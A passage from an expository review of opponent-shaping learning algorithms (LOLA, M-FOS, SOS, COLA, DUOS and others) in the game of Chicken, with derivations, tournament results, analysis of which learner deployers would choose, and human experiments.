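where η is the look-ahead rate. This is the naive rule from before, with η in place of player two's real step size, which may be different. Player one then asks which change in x would most improve its payoff after that step. Its payoff x − y − cxy can also be written as x − (1 + cx)y, so after the assumed step it is

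x − (1 + cx)(y + η(1 − cx)).

The slope of this expression as x changes is

1 − cy + 2ηc²x.

The first part, 1 − cy, is the naive slope. The rest is the sum of two effects. First, player one anticipates player two's step. If x is above 1/c, player two should become more likely to swerve, which makes going straight safer. Anticipating the step adds −ηc(1 − cx) to the slope. Second, player one shapes the step. Raising x gives player two a stronger reason to swerve, and player one gains whenever player two swerves more. Shaping the step adds ηc(1 + cx). The terms without an x cancel, which leaves 2ηc²x.

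In one example from reduced-stakes Chicken, both players go straight half the time and the look-ahead rate is 0.1. The naive slope is −0.5, so a naive learner would move towards swerving. The extra term of 0.9 gives a LOLA learner a slope of 0.4, so it moves towards going straight.

The extra term is never negative, so in Table A LOLA always pushes its user towards going straight. The push is stronger the more often the user already goes straight.

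### When two LOLA learners keep crashing

If both players always go straight, the naive slope is 1 − c, which is negative, so two naive learners would start to swerve. For two LOLA learners, the slope is 1 − c + 2ηc². It is positive, and both keep going straight, if

η > (c − 1) / (2c²).

This threshold is about 0.005 at full stakes and 0.11 at reduced stakes. With a look-ahead rate of 0.005 at full stakes, each player expects the other's probability of going straight to fall from 1 to about 0.5 in the next step. Neither probability falls, because each player is waiting for the other. The rule doesn't compare the predicted step with what the opponent actually did, so both players make the same prediction again in the next round.

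Other versions of the method have different thresholds. Hutter explains that Foerster and colleagues originally kept only the naive slope and the shaping effect. LookAhead, an older method from 2010, keeps only the naive slope and the anticipation effect. Both can also leave two players crashing permanently.

| Method | Added to the naive slope | Threshold at full stakes | Threshold at reduced stakes |
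|---|---|---|---|
| LookAhead | Anticipation | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| LOLA as first published | Shaping | 0.0098 | 0.17 |
| LOLA with both effects | Anticipation and shaping | 0.005 | 0.11 |

Below the threshold, LOLA still makes crashes more common between players who start from the same strategy. Each player's probability of going straight settles at 1/(c(1 − 2ηc)) instead of 1/c. With reduced stakes and a look-ahead rate of 0.1, each goes straight 83% of the time instead of 33%, and the expected payoff per game falls from −0.33 to −2.08. Players who start from different strategies can still end up with one going straight and the other swerving, as naive learners do.

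A LOLA learner can also fail to yield to a driver who will never swerve. Against such a driver, its slope is 1 − c + 2ηc²x. With full stakes and a look-ahead rate of 0.05, this is positive whenever the learner already goes straight more than 10% of the time, so it escalates and crashes. With reduced stakes and the same look-ahead rate, the slope is always negative and the learner yields.

For a given look-ahead rate, a LOLA learner is more likely to get stuck in a crash when the crash is more severe. The harsher penalty gives the opponent a stronger incentive to swerve, so the learner predicts a larger concession. However, this result depends on the payoff units. Dividing all payoffs by c before training changes the threshold to (c − 1)/(2c), which is 0.495 at full stakes and 0.33 at reduced stakes, and this reverses the order.

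These thresholds apply only when the learner adjusts the probability x directly and the predicted probability may fall below 0. In published experiments, the learner usually adjusts the log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), instead. Every value of the log-odds corresponds to a valid probability, so a step can't go out of range. But a step of the same size changes the probability much less when the player is already nearly certain to go straight or to swerve.

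### A tournament at full stakes

Lu and colleagues ran four kinds of learner against each other in full-stakes Chicken. Each pair started from random strategies and updated them 100 times. The researchers calculated expected payoffs directly instead of playing out sample games, and ran each experiment ten times.

Besides naive learning and LOLA, they included two methods of their own. M-MAML learns a good starting strategy and then follows the naive rule. M-FOS, short for Model-Free Opponent Shaping, learns a rule for changing its strategy in response to the opponent. The table gives the average payoff of the learner named at the left of each row.

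| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against M-MAML | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 0.00 | −0.97 | −0.27 | −1.03 |
| **LOLA** | 0.94 | −85.96 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| **M-MAML** | 0.27 | −0.42 | −0.15 | −1.08 |
| **M-FOS** | 0.97 | −0.94 | 0.86 | −0.01 |

LOLA gets almost the highest possible payoff against a naive learner and close to the lowest against a copy of itself. The average payoff between two copies is −85.96, which means they crashed in about 86% of games, because the payoffs for winning and for swerving alone cancel out. Lu and colleagues report that, after a single update against most random strategies, LOLA goes straight with high probability. They suggest it would keep going straight whether or not the opponent swerved.

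Two naive learners average 0, but their individual results are unequal if one ends up always winning and the other always yielding, as in the earlier calculations for Table A.

Someone might still choose LOLA because it beats every other learner in the table and does very badly only against a copy of itself. If a fraction q of opponents used LOLA and the rest were naive, a LOLA user would average 0.94 − 86.9q and a naive user −0.97q, so LOLA would do better as long as fewer than about 1.1% of opponents used it. That threshold is close to the 1% at which committing to go straight stops being worthwhile in full-stakes Chicken.

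### How M-FOS learns

LOLA looks only one step ahead and needs to know the opponent's payoffs and learning rule. M-FOS needs neither. It treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a game in its own right, which its designers call the meta-game. In Chicken, one round of the meta-game works as follows:

1. M-FOS observes the strategies that both players used in the last round.
2. A neural network takes these as input and chooses M-FOS's next strategy.
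3. The opponent updates its own strategy by its usual rule.
4. M-FOS receives its expected payoff from the new pair of strategies.

After 100 rounds, the opponent starts again from a new random strategy. M-FOS adjusts its network to raise its total payoff over the 100 rounds, so it can take an early loss that makes the opponent easier to exploit later. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) calls each sequence of 100 rounds a trial and each round an episode. The opponent learns after every episode, while the M-FOS network changes only between trials.

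Khan and colleagues point out that an agent that could not adapt within a trial would be easy to beat in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent could learn the best response to its fixed strategy. In Chicken, being unable to adapt is not a weakness for a driver who always goes straight, because the opponent's best response is to yield.

When two M-FOS agents train against each other, each may learn to expect the other to yield. To address this, Lu and colleagues first train each agent only against naive learners, then slowly lower the probability of meeting one from 1 to 0, replacing them with other M-FOS agents. The idea comes partly from the "tracing procedure", a method for choosing among equilibria. In this procedure, players start from a shared guess about each other and gradually adjust it.

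A gradual change may help because M-FOS would have a reason to change course once about 1% of its opponents were as committed as it is. The 1% threshold is only a rough guide, since M-FOS agents adapt during a trial.

In self-play, M-FOS averages −0.01, the same as the mixed equilibrium. The two agents trained together on the same schedule, so this score doesn't measure how an M-FOS agent would do against one that another developer had trained separately. The agent that scores 0.97 against naive learners is also a different trained agent, since M-FOS trains for each opponent.

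M-FOS's one poor result, −0.94 against LOLA, comes from its random starting strategy. Much depends on who commits first in Chicken between shapers, as it does between drivers, and LOLA is already going straight after its first update, before M-FOS can influence it. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its starting strategy as well, its average rose to 0.5 and LOLA's fell to −1.5. The two averages add up to −1, which corresponds to a crash in about 0.5% of games.

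### Agents that can predict each other

Hutter tested LOLA on agents that can do more than choose a fixed probability of going straight. Before a single game of Chicken, each agent may predict how the other will play against it and respond to the prediction. Its strategy has four parts:

- how often it predicts the opponent at all
- how often it swerves when it makes no prediction
- how often it swerves if it predicts that the opponent will swerve
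- how often it swerves if it predicts that the opponent will go straight.

Each agent must act without a prediction at least 0.1% of the time. Otherwise, two agents could go on predicting each other's predictions forever.

Such an agent can make a conditional offer, swerving if it predicts that the other will swerve and going straight otherwise. This is similar to Godfather's strategy in repeated play, but it works within a single game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA learners found such offers and almost always cooperated when the look-ahead rate was about three times their real step size.

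For Chicken, Hutter used the payoffs in Table B. The agents took 1,000 learning steps with a step size of 1, and Hutter ran 100 experiments for each of several look-ahead rates between 0.1 and 100. He compared LOLA with SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping). Alistair Letcher and colleagues designed SOS in 2018 to correct LOLA's "arrogance", its tendency to assume that the opponent will adapt. SOS adds the shaping effect to LookAhead but scales it down at each step so that the shaping never reverses LookAhead's direction.

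He also ran two versions of each method. The exact version calculates the learner's payoff at the opponent's predicted strategy. The first-order version, which is closer to both methods as originally published, estimates that payoff by assuming it changes linearly with the opponent's parameters.

| | Low look-ahead rate | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact LOLA | One swerves, one goes straight | Both swerving becomes the most likely outcome for some rates | No collapse into mutual crashing |
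| Exact SOS | One swerves, one goes straight | Same | Same |
| First-order LOLA and SOS | One swerves, one goes straight | Varies | Both go straight, if the rate is high enough |

The best outcome for the pair, both swerving, appears only with exact LOLA and within a range of look-ahead rates. Hutter also tried infinitely repeated Chicken, where agents respond to each other's last moves instead of predictions. Across a wide range of look-ahead rates, both players swerved more often in the repeated game than in the single game.

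SOS's crashes are surprising because it was designed to prevent this kind of failure. Hutter traces them to LookAhead. When both agents go straight, the naive slope points towards swerving. But LookAhead calculates its slope from a prediction that the other agent will move towards swerving, so its slope can point towards going straight. In Table A with probabilities, LookAhead's slope when both go straight is (c − 1)(ηc − 1), which is positive for any look-ahead rate η above 1/c. SOS follows LookAhead's direction, so it still has the arrogance that comes from anticipating the other agent's move, even though it removes the arrogance that comes from shaping.

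Unequal look-ahead rates let one agent outmanoeuvre the other. When one LOLA learner had a rate of 3 and the other a rate of 1, the learner with the higher rate mostly went straight and got close to the maximum of 40, while the other almost always swerved. An SOS learner with a rate of 3 did the same, but it stopped responding to predictions and just went straight. Developers therefore have a reason to adjust the rate strategically, which Hutter studied separately.

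### Does exact LOLA crash?

Hutter's results suggest that the first-order approximation causes the crashes. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) found the same in full-stakes Chicken, without any mutual prediction. At high look-ahead rates, first-order LOLA and SOS crashed in self-play, while exact LOLA swerved. Chicken was the only game tested in which exact and first-order LOLA behaved differently.

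Their main aim was to remove an inconsistency in LOLA. A LOLA learner assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when the opponent also uses LOLA. One could build a second-order learner that assumes a LOLA opponent, a third-order learner that assumes a second-order opponent, and so on, but the learners' updates can diverge as the order rises. In Chicken, the updates became less consistent with each order once the look-ahead rate passed a threshold between 0.01 and 0.05.

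COLA, or Consistent LOLA, avoids this regress. It trains two neural networks, one for each player, to produce updates that are each correct given the other. On Willi and colleagues' measure of inconsistency, COLA scored 0.03 in Chicken at a look-ahead rate of 0.5, compared with 643 for exact LOLA and 4,320 for the fourth-order version.

COLA agents swerved too, but this is weak evidence that consistency prevents crashes, because agents using exact LOLA and higher-order LOLA also swerved at high look-ahead rates, even though their updates were very inconsistent. Willi and colleagues also prove that consistent updates can still move players away from stable solutions in the Tandem game, and conclude that opponent shaping can remain arrogant even when it is consistent.

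Levi and colleagues later reported the opposite result for exact LOLA. In their full-stakes runs, it did as well as possible against a naive learner but crashed against a copy of itself. They used a step size of 0.1 and a look-ahead rate of 25, and averaged over 100 trials. They cite the COLA experiments as evidence that opponent-shaping methods fail in Chicken, although exact LOLA had swerved in those experiments. Lu and colleagues, in whose tournament LOLA crashed, also give LOLA's formula in its exact form.

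The largest visible difference is the look-ahead rate. Willi and colleagues used rates of 0.04 and 0.5, and wrote the rate and the step size with the same symbol. A rate of 25 is 50 times their higher rate. The calculations below for Table A suggest that this difference could be enough to reverse the result. They assume that all the learners adjust log-odds, and they do not come from any of the experiments.

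In log-odds, player one expects player two's log-odds of going straight to change by

η y(1 − y)(1 − cx).

Suppose both players go straight 99% of the time at full stakes. With a look-ahead rate of 0.5, each expects the other's probability of going straight to fall only to 98%. Crashing still looks almost certain, so the exact slope points towards swerving. With a rate of 25, each expects that probability to fall to almost zero, so the slope points towards going straight.

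The next calculation applies the exact method from a starting point where player one goes straight 95% of the time and player two 93%. With the look-ahead rate and step size both at 0.5, player one's probability of going straight rises to 98% after one step and player two's falls to 88%. After the second step, player two's is 6%, so player two gives way and the players avoid the crash. With a look-ahead rate of 25 and a step size of 0.1, both probabilities rise slightly and neither player yields.

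Two exact LOLA learners with a rate of 0.5 may first escalate together and then separate. If they stay exactly equal, their gradients point towards going straight until both do so about 94% of the time, or about 99.8% with a rate of 25. "Swerving" in the COLA experiments may therefore mean that one player yielded while the other won, which would be good for the pair's total payoff but not for the player who yielded.

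The first-order version fails for a different reason. Its slope in log-odds is

x(1 − x) × (1 − cy + 2ηc²x × y²(1 − y)²).

Suppose that both players go straight half the time at full stakes, and that the look-ahead rate and the step size are both 0.5. The first-order method then in effect predicts that the opponent's probability of going straight will fall from 50% to −103%, which is impossible. This makes going straight look so attractive that each player's log-odds of doing so rise by about 33 in one step, which brings the probability to almost 1. The factor x(1 − x) is then almost zero, so the probability barely changes again, however bad the learner's payoffs are. The exact method predicts a fall to 0.2% and raises each player's own probability only from 50% to 57%.

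This may also help explain the tournament scores. In the tournament, LOLA became almost certain to go straight after one update. From even odds, the exact method would need a step size much larger than 0.5 to do that, but the first-order method does it easily. A large step size or some use of the first-order formula could therefore account for the average of −85.96, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

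The length of a run could also matter. With a look-ahead rate of 25 and a step size of 0.1, two exact LOLA learners that start near even odds would take about 1,000 steps to reach 99%, and more than 3,000 to reach 99.7%. Small differences between them would start to grow quickly enough for one to yield only after that point. In related runs with the same LOLA settings, Levi and colleagues used 1,000 steps per episode. The crash they observed might therefore be a very long standoff rather than a permanent state, although the players would still receive −100 per game while it lasted.

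Hutter's exact LOLA learners avoided mutual crashing even at high look-ahead rates, but their payoffs produced slopes about ten times as large and their step size was ten times as large, so 1,000 steps took them much further. A crash in Table B is also less severe relative to the gain from winning, roughly as in Table A with c = 4. Hutter's agents could also respond to predictions of each other, which gave them a way to reward swerving.

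The look-ahead rate also affects how well the Stackelberg interpretation fits these methods. Levi and colleagues treat LOLA as an approximation to leading, in which one learning step by the opponent stands in for its best response. At a rate of 25, that step is large enough to come close to a best response at most strategies, and two such learners fail as two leaders would. At a rate of 0.5, the approximation breaks down once both players are nearly certain to go straight, because the predicted concession is then too small. Experiments could test this explanation by varying the look-ahead rate, step size and number of steps separately for both versions of LOLA.

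Varying the crash penalty would also be useful. If the penalty is reduced to c = 3, the look-ahead rate is 25 and both players go straight 99% of the time, each predicts that the other's probability of going straight will fall only to 98%. The exact slope then points towards swerving. With the full penalty, the same rate keeps both players going straight. A method that escalates because it predicts the opponent will back down could therefore pass a test with the reduced penalty but fail it with the full one.

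## Simulations of choosing which learner or objective to deploy

The people who deploy an agent choose its look-ahead rate, learning method and objective before it plays, and the best choice of each depends on what the other agent uses. The deployers are therefore playing a game with each other, in which each strategy is a learner and the payoffs are what the learners earn.

### Choosing a look-ahead rate

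Hutter studied this game for LOLA learners. Each deployer picks a look-ahead rate, the agents learn as in his earlier experiments, where they could predict each other, and each deployer receives the payoff from one final game. Table B gives the average payoff for the deployer whose rate is at the left of each row.

| | Against rate 1 | Against rate 3 | Against rate 10 | Against rate 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
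| **Rate 1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| **Rate 3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **Rate 10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **Rate 30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A rate of 3 is the best reply to rates of 1 and 3. Against rates of 10 and 30, it does slightly worse than a rate of 1, but the difference is within the margin of error. A deployer can therefore choose 3 without knowing what the other deployer has chosen. Looking further ahead doesn't help, since a learner with a rate of 10 always yields to one with a rate of 1. Hutter suggests that a very high rate fails because the opponent's current slope poorly predicts where the opponent will be many steps later.

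When both deployers choose a rate of 3, they get about 21 each. This is close to the average of 20 they would get if one agent always yielded, and well below the 30 from mutual swerving. Two learners with a rate of 1 get 22.5 each, but the margins of error are too wide to show that this is better. If the averages are accurate, the choice between 1 and 3 is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 33.0, R = 22.5, P = 21.2 and S = 9.8.

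In Hutter's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing a learner is easy. Two naive learners both end up confessing and get 10 each, but a LOLA learner with a rate of 3 gets at least 29 out of a possible 30 against a copy of itself and against learners with every other rate in the table. Having a higher rate than the opponent gives a learner no advantage.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to an agent that always confesses is to confess too, so that agent gets only 10. Its deployer would do better with an agent that offers to keep silent if the other does. An agent that never swerves in Chicken gets 40, because the other agent's best reply is to swerve. Each deployer wants the agent that the other's agent yields to, and mutual swerving is only second best for both.

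The choice of learning method can create similar problems. Hutter paired LOLA and SOS learners in the Tandem game and found that a learner did better with LOLA whichever method its opponent used, although two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners. He therefore expects competing deployers to choose LOLA unless they coordinate. In Lu and colleagues' full-stakes tournament, LOLA beat naive learners but crashed against a copy of itself, so the choice between LOLA and naive learning was itself a game of Chicken, almost the same as the one the agents played.

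*Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) gives a more general reason to doubt that delegation would remove the conflict. It considers language models that each guide part of a population. In a one-shot version where each model's payoff is proportional to that of the players it guides, the population plays a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game whenever the models are in equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium of that game can arise this way. For the game in Table A, these are the same three equilibria as before.

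### Misinforming one's own agent

Deployers can also gain by misreporting their own interests to their agents, as Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) show for no-regret learners in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*. In one example, two firms each tell a learning agent their unit production cost, and the agents decide how much to produce. If both firms report the true cost of 1/2, each earns 1/36. If one firm reports 3/8 instead, its agent produces more, which leads the other agent to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. When both firms misreport strategically, they report 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each.

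In Chicken, the obvious lie for a deployer to tell its own agent is that crashes are mild. Suppose two naive learners play full-stakes Chicken with a step size of 0.005, both starting with a one-half probability of going straight, and player one's deployer tells its agent that the penalty for a crash is only 3. Player one's agent hardly changes its strategy at first, while player two's agent stops going straight after three steps. Over about 100 further steps, player one's agent moves from going straight half the time to always going straight, and from then on it wins every game.

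If both deployers tell this lie, their agents behave as they would in reduced-stakes Chicken, but each crash still lowers each deployer's payoff by 100. In the reduced-stakes run described earlier, the players started at 51% and 49% and could expect about 31 crashes before one gave way. Each deployer would therefore lose about 3,000, compared with 34 if both had told the truth.

Deployers of naive learners also have a reason to make them learn slowly, because the slower learner usually wins. But if both deployers halve the step size, the standoff lasts twice as long. In the reduced-stakes run, each player's loss from crashes would rise from 92 to about 184. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) similarly studies firms that set the learning rates of their pricing programs. Those programs reach the same competitive equilibrium at any rates, so the rates affect only the profits along the way,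 whereas in Chicken they can also affect who wins.

### Welfare Function Search

Levi and colleagues leave the choice of objective to the agent. Their method, Welfare Function Search, trains the agent many times with different welfare functions and keeps the ones that earn it the most. In their Chicken experiment, the menu of functions was greedy, egalitarian and fairness, and the method worked as follows:

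1. Set up a batch of 100 runs, and give each a welfare function drawn at random from the menu.
2. In each run, use exact LOLA to maximise that function for 1,000 learning steps.
3. Record the agent's own payoff at the end, whichever function it was maximising.
4. Reset the strategies of all the agents.
5. Choose a function for each run in the next batch. To do so, pick one finished run at random for each function, compare the recorded payoffs, and use the function with the highest.
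6. Return to step 2.

The agent may therefore adopt an unselfish objective because doing so serves its own interests. Levi and colleagues ran the method for three episodes in full-stakes Chicken and averaged the results over five random seeds. Against a naive learner, the agent settled on the greedy function and did as well as ordinary exact LOLA. In self-play, both agents switched from the greedy function to a mixture of the egalitarian and fairness functions, and they avoided the crash that two exact LOLA learners had in the same study. Levi and colleagues conclude that the method has solved the "chicken catastrophe".

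A rough calculation shows why the greedy function disappears so quickly in self-play. Suppose that greedy agents always go straight, and that unselfish agents (egalitarian and fairness) go straight 1.1% of the time, slightly more than the 1% at the mixed equilibrium. A greedy agent then gets −100 against another greedy agent and, on average, −0.11 against an unselfish one. An unselfish agent averages −2.09 against a greedy agent and −0.01 against another unselfish one. In step 5, greedy wins only if its sampled run was against an unselfish opponent and the sampled runs for both other functions were against greedy ones. The greedy function's share of the batch falls from 33% in the first episode to about 7% in the second and 0.5% in the third.

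The result depends on which side of the tie the unselfish agents end up on. If they went straight 0.9% of the time instead of 1.1%, a greedy agent would get 0.09 against them, the best payoff available. Its share would then rise from 33% to 67% and fall back to 33%, and many pairs would still crash. The numerical search Levi and colleagues used to calculate the egalitarian strategies stopped on the safe side, at 1.1%, but a learning program might not.

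Step 5 also uses only the order of the payoffs. A crash ranks last whether it is worth −100 or −3, so the step gives the same shares in full-stakes and reduced-stakes Chicken. The method applies no extra penalty to an objective that occasionally leads to disaster.

The method requires an opponent that starts afresh after every episode, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but not with a rival's agent in the real world. If the developer simulates the rival instead, the result depends on how accurate the simulation is. The search also includes crashes, since both agents would be greedy in about 11 of the 100 pairs in the first episode of self-play.

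The set of candidate functions is fixed in advance, and the published procedure cannot restore a function once it has dropped out of the batch. An agent that dropped the greedy function in self-play could not return to it when it met a naive learner without restarting the search. The published test was also small, since a strategy in one-shot Chicken is a single probability.

### What a stubborn opponent would gain

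Levi and colleagues tested the method against naive learners and copies of itself, but not against an opponent that always goes straight. If exact LOLA adjusts log-odds, the predicted change in this opponent's probability of going straight is zero. A greedy learner would therefore gain nothing by pressuring it and would probably learn to swerve, for a payoff of −1. An egalitarian learner would probably also learn to swerve, because it is the player who does worse and swerving raises its payoff.

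A learner that maximises fairness goes straight against a stubborn driver, because yielding leaves a gap of 2 between the payoffs while a crash makes them equal. It gets −100. The search would therefore drop fairness and keep the other two functions, and the learner would end up yielding, which is the best reply. The stubborn driver would then get 1 in every later game.

Welfare Function Search would thus protect its user from a permanent crash but not from bullying. Deployers choosing between this method and an agent that always goes straight therefore again face almost exactly the payoffs of full-stakes Chicken. If both use the method, each gets about 0. If one switches to the agent that always goes straight, that deployer gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both switch, each gets −100.

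A stubborn opponent would gain nothing against a method that kept strictly to the egalitarian strategy, so deployers would have no reason to switch to a stubborn learner. But if an opponent was stubborn anyway, the method's user would lose more than by yielding.

### Punishing departures from a cooperative learning method

In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a June 2020 draft, Clifton and Riché propose agents that punish an opponent for learning in the wrong way. They call the game in which deployers choose learning methods a "learning game". A pair of learning methods is a "learning equilibrium" if neither deployer would gain by submitting a different method.

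In Clifton and Riché's approach, the deployers agree on a welfare function and a method for maximising it. Each agent follows that method and checks whether the other does too. If it detects a deviation, it switches for a limited time to a strategy that minimises the other agent's payoff. Clifton and Riché prove that two such agents form a learning equilibrium if each can verify the other's strategy and certain other conditions hold. For example, punishment must leave a player worse off than cooperation does, and no mistake may have permanent effects on the environment. A game of Chicken in which a driver can die in a crash does not meet the second of these conditions.

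Real agents would usually see only each other's actions, so in *Towards cooperation in learning games* Clifton and Riché tested a version called learning tit-for-tat, which infers the other agent's method from its behaviour. The agent fits two models to the opponent's recent actions, one of an opponent learning to maximise the agreed welfare function and one that allows any behaviour. If the flexible model fits sufficiently better, the agent punishes the opponent for one episode of 20 games.

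They did not try it on Chicken. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game of collecting coins, two of these agents learned to cooperate. An agent designed to cheat whenever it predicted that the test would not detect the cheating also learned to cooperate. Punishment also worked against a naive learner, but it substantially reduced the punisher's own payoff.

The strictness of the test is another strategic choice. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth −1 to each player and mutual confession −2. Over 4,000 games, two agents with a strict test averaged −1.28 and −1.20, probably because of false alarms, while two with a lenient test averaged −1.11 each. But an exploiter got −0.98 against an agent with the lenient test, which got −1.41. In the equilibrium of the game between deployers, one uses the lenient test 88% of the time and the strict one otherwise, and the other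 submits an exploiter 12% of the time. Over longer periods, all the pairings settled into cooperation.

False alarms would be more dangerous in Chicken. If each agent wrongly suspected the other in 5% of episodes, independently, both would punish at the same time in one episode out of 400. The crashes would reduce each player's average payoff per game by 0.25 with full stakes, compared with less than 0.01 with reduced stakes. Clifton and Riché's agents avoid simultaneous punishment by announcing when they punish, since an agent does not punish while the other is punishing it. In Chicken, however, a punisher wins every game in which the other accepts the punishment, so a deployer would gain from an agent that made false accusations.

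Against an agent that always goes straight, learning tit-for-tat might alternate between an episode of punishment and an episode of swerving. With full stakes, it would then average −50.5 per game and the stubborn agent −49.5. With reduced stakes, they would average −2 and −1. Knowing about the punishment beforehand should deter a deployer from choosing the stubborn agent. Once both agents are running, punishment only adds to the damage if the stubborn one cannot change.

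### A learned rule that refuses to yield

The most recent method tested on Chicken is DUOS, a learning rule produced by training instead of derived by hand (Lee, Wang and colleagues, *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, 2026). After each match of 20 games, a neural network uses the agent's own record of the match and its payoff table to adjust how likely the agent is to choose each action after each possible outcome of the previous game. DUOS doesn't need access to the opponent's strategy or payoffs.

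The researchers trained the network to maximise the agent's payoff over 100 matches. Its opponents were copies of itself 40% of the time, naive learners 40% of the time, and agents that almost always chose the same action the other 20%. In self-play, they credited each copy with the average of their two payoffs, so cooperation between copies was partly built into the objective. They then continued training against opponents designed to exploit the rule.

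For the Chicken tournament, the researchers used a rule trained only on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The Chicken payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0. At the mixed equilibrium, each player goes straight half the time, as in Table A with c = 2, so a crash is milder relative to the other payoffs than in reduced-stakes Chicken. Each pairing played 50 matches, and the researchers repeated this 128 times.

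| Opponent | DUOS gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of DUOS | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| Naive learner | 3.51 | 1.74 |
| LOLA with an estimate of the opponent's strategy | 2.44 | 2.54 |
| M-FOS | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| SHAPER (from Khan and colleagues) | 0.07 | 0.27 |

Two copies of DUOS playing each other swerved almost all the time, but DUOS did not yield to M-FOS or SHAPER, which go straight. The two players' payoffs in each of those pairings add up to so little that they must have crashed in more than 90% of games. A naive learner did yield to M-FOS and SHAPER, and got 0.98 against each. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER had mainly learned to exploit, since they had trained only against naive learners.

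DUOS came third out of seven on average payoff, excluding self-play. It had come first before the researchers added SHAPER, which shows how much such rankings depend on the number of stubborn entrants. In the field without SHAPER, a rule trained on Chicken scored 2.11, compared with 1.81 for the one trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The extra training against exploiters made no clear difference in Chicken.

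The refusal to yield has an advantage for deployers. If both used DUOS, neither would gain by switching to another method in the tournament, because DUOS got 2.92 against a copy of itself and none of the other six entrants got more than 2.54 against it. Hutter's learners with a rate of 3 were also best replies to each other, but they got little more than they would have if one had always yielded.

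This stability depends on learners crashing rather than yielding, and the tournament's penalty for crashing was small. DUOS lost about 0.9 per game by crashing with M-FOS instead of yielding. If it crashed equally often in full-stakes Chicken, it would average about −92 per game, compared with −1 for yielding. Lee and colleagues did not vary the crash penalty, so their results do not show whether DUOS would start to yield if the penalty were larger.

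## What people do when the crash penalty is varied

People also learn Chicken by playing it, and behavioural scientists have studied the game since at least Rapoport and Chammah's *The Game of Chicken* (1966). If people play the mixed equilibrium, they should go straight more often when the crash penalty is small relative to the gain from winning. The cleanest test would change only the crash payoff. Two later experiments with different payoff tables allow a rougher comparison.

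Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had 192 people play 20 rounds of Chicken against changing opponents. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had groups of 10 or 12 people play for two minutes at a time. Each person could switch actions at any moment, and their payoff accumulated continuously based on their own current action and those of everyone else in the group.

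| | T, R, S, P | Predicted share going straight | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duffy and Feltovich** | 9, 7, 3, 0 | 40% | 41% |
| **Oprea and colleagues** | 15, 9, 3, 0 | 67% | about 67% |

Payoffs were also close to the prediction. Duffy and Feltovich's players averaged 5.39 points, compared with 5.4 at the mixed equilibrium. By the end of each two-minute period, Oprea and colleagues' players were earning about 55% of what they would have earned if all had swerved, compared with a predicted 56%.

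The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the crash payoff did not cause it. In both tables the payoff is 0 for a crash and 3 for swerving alone. The tables differ in how much a player gains by going straight against a swerving opponent, which is 2 in the first and 6 in the second. The mixed equilibrium depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, but real people might react differently to a harsher crash than to a smaller prize.

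Both crashes are also mild. They give the same mixtures as c = 2.5 and c = 1.5 in Table A, so even the crash in reduced-stakes Chicken is harsher than either. A more demanding test would keep Oprea and colleagues' other payoffs and lower the crash payoff from 0 to −15. The predicted share going straight would fall from 67% to 25%, and the predicted average payoff would rise from 5 to 7.5 even though the crash is worse.

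If the crash becomes less bad than being the only one to swerve, Chicken turns into a Prisoner's Dilemma. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* cites earlier findings that people cooperate significantly less in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma than in repeated Chicken when the average payoff across the four outcomes is the same. One would expect this if fear of a crash is part of what makes people swerve.

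### One population or two

The averages in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment hide differences between sessions. In seven of the 16 sessions, play was close to the mixed equilibrium after the first five rounds. In the other nine, people in one player position went straight more often than those in the other, and in three of those sessions the gap grew over time.

Oprea and colleagues tested directly whether such a split depends on who plays whom. In half of the periods, each person played against everyone else in the session. In the other half, the session was divided into two groups, and each person played only against the other group. The instructions described both arrangements, but nobody knew which one was in use, and the screen looked the same in both. Every player started each period with a random action.

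When everyone played everyone, the share going straight reached two thirds within a few seconds and stayed there. When these players were divided into the same two groups on paper, the groups' shares differed by an average of 23 percentage points by the end of a period, about what chance would produce in groups of five or six. When each group played only the other, the gap was about 60 points. One group went straight most of the time and the other mostly swerved, as in the model of territory owners and intruders.

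The split reduced crashes and raised the total payoff to 77% of the maximum, but it made earnings much more unequal. If the split were complete, the yielding group would earn 3 per person and the other group 15. Oprea and colleagues chose these payoffs to give half the players a strong reason to resist, but most of those players yielded anyway.

The yielding group separated less completely than the winning one, probably because it had less to gain. A player earns 3 more by swerving when all opponents go straight, but 6 more by going straight when all opponents swerve. A more severe crash would increase the gain from swerving without changing the gain from going straight, so it should make the yielding group more consistent.

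The length of play also matters. Oprea and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 10 to 16 rounds per game, in which two-group play came within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14% of cases. In the replicator model, the groups separate slowly when a crash is mild. Near the mixed equilibrium, the gap between them grows only half as fast for c = 1.5 as at reduced stakes.

History affected which group won. Sometimes the random starting actions put one group above the two-thirds mark and the other below it. If this split matched the previous period's result, the same group won again about 90% of the time. If it was the reverse, the previous winner lost about half the time.

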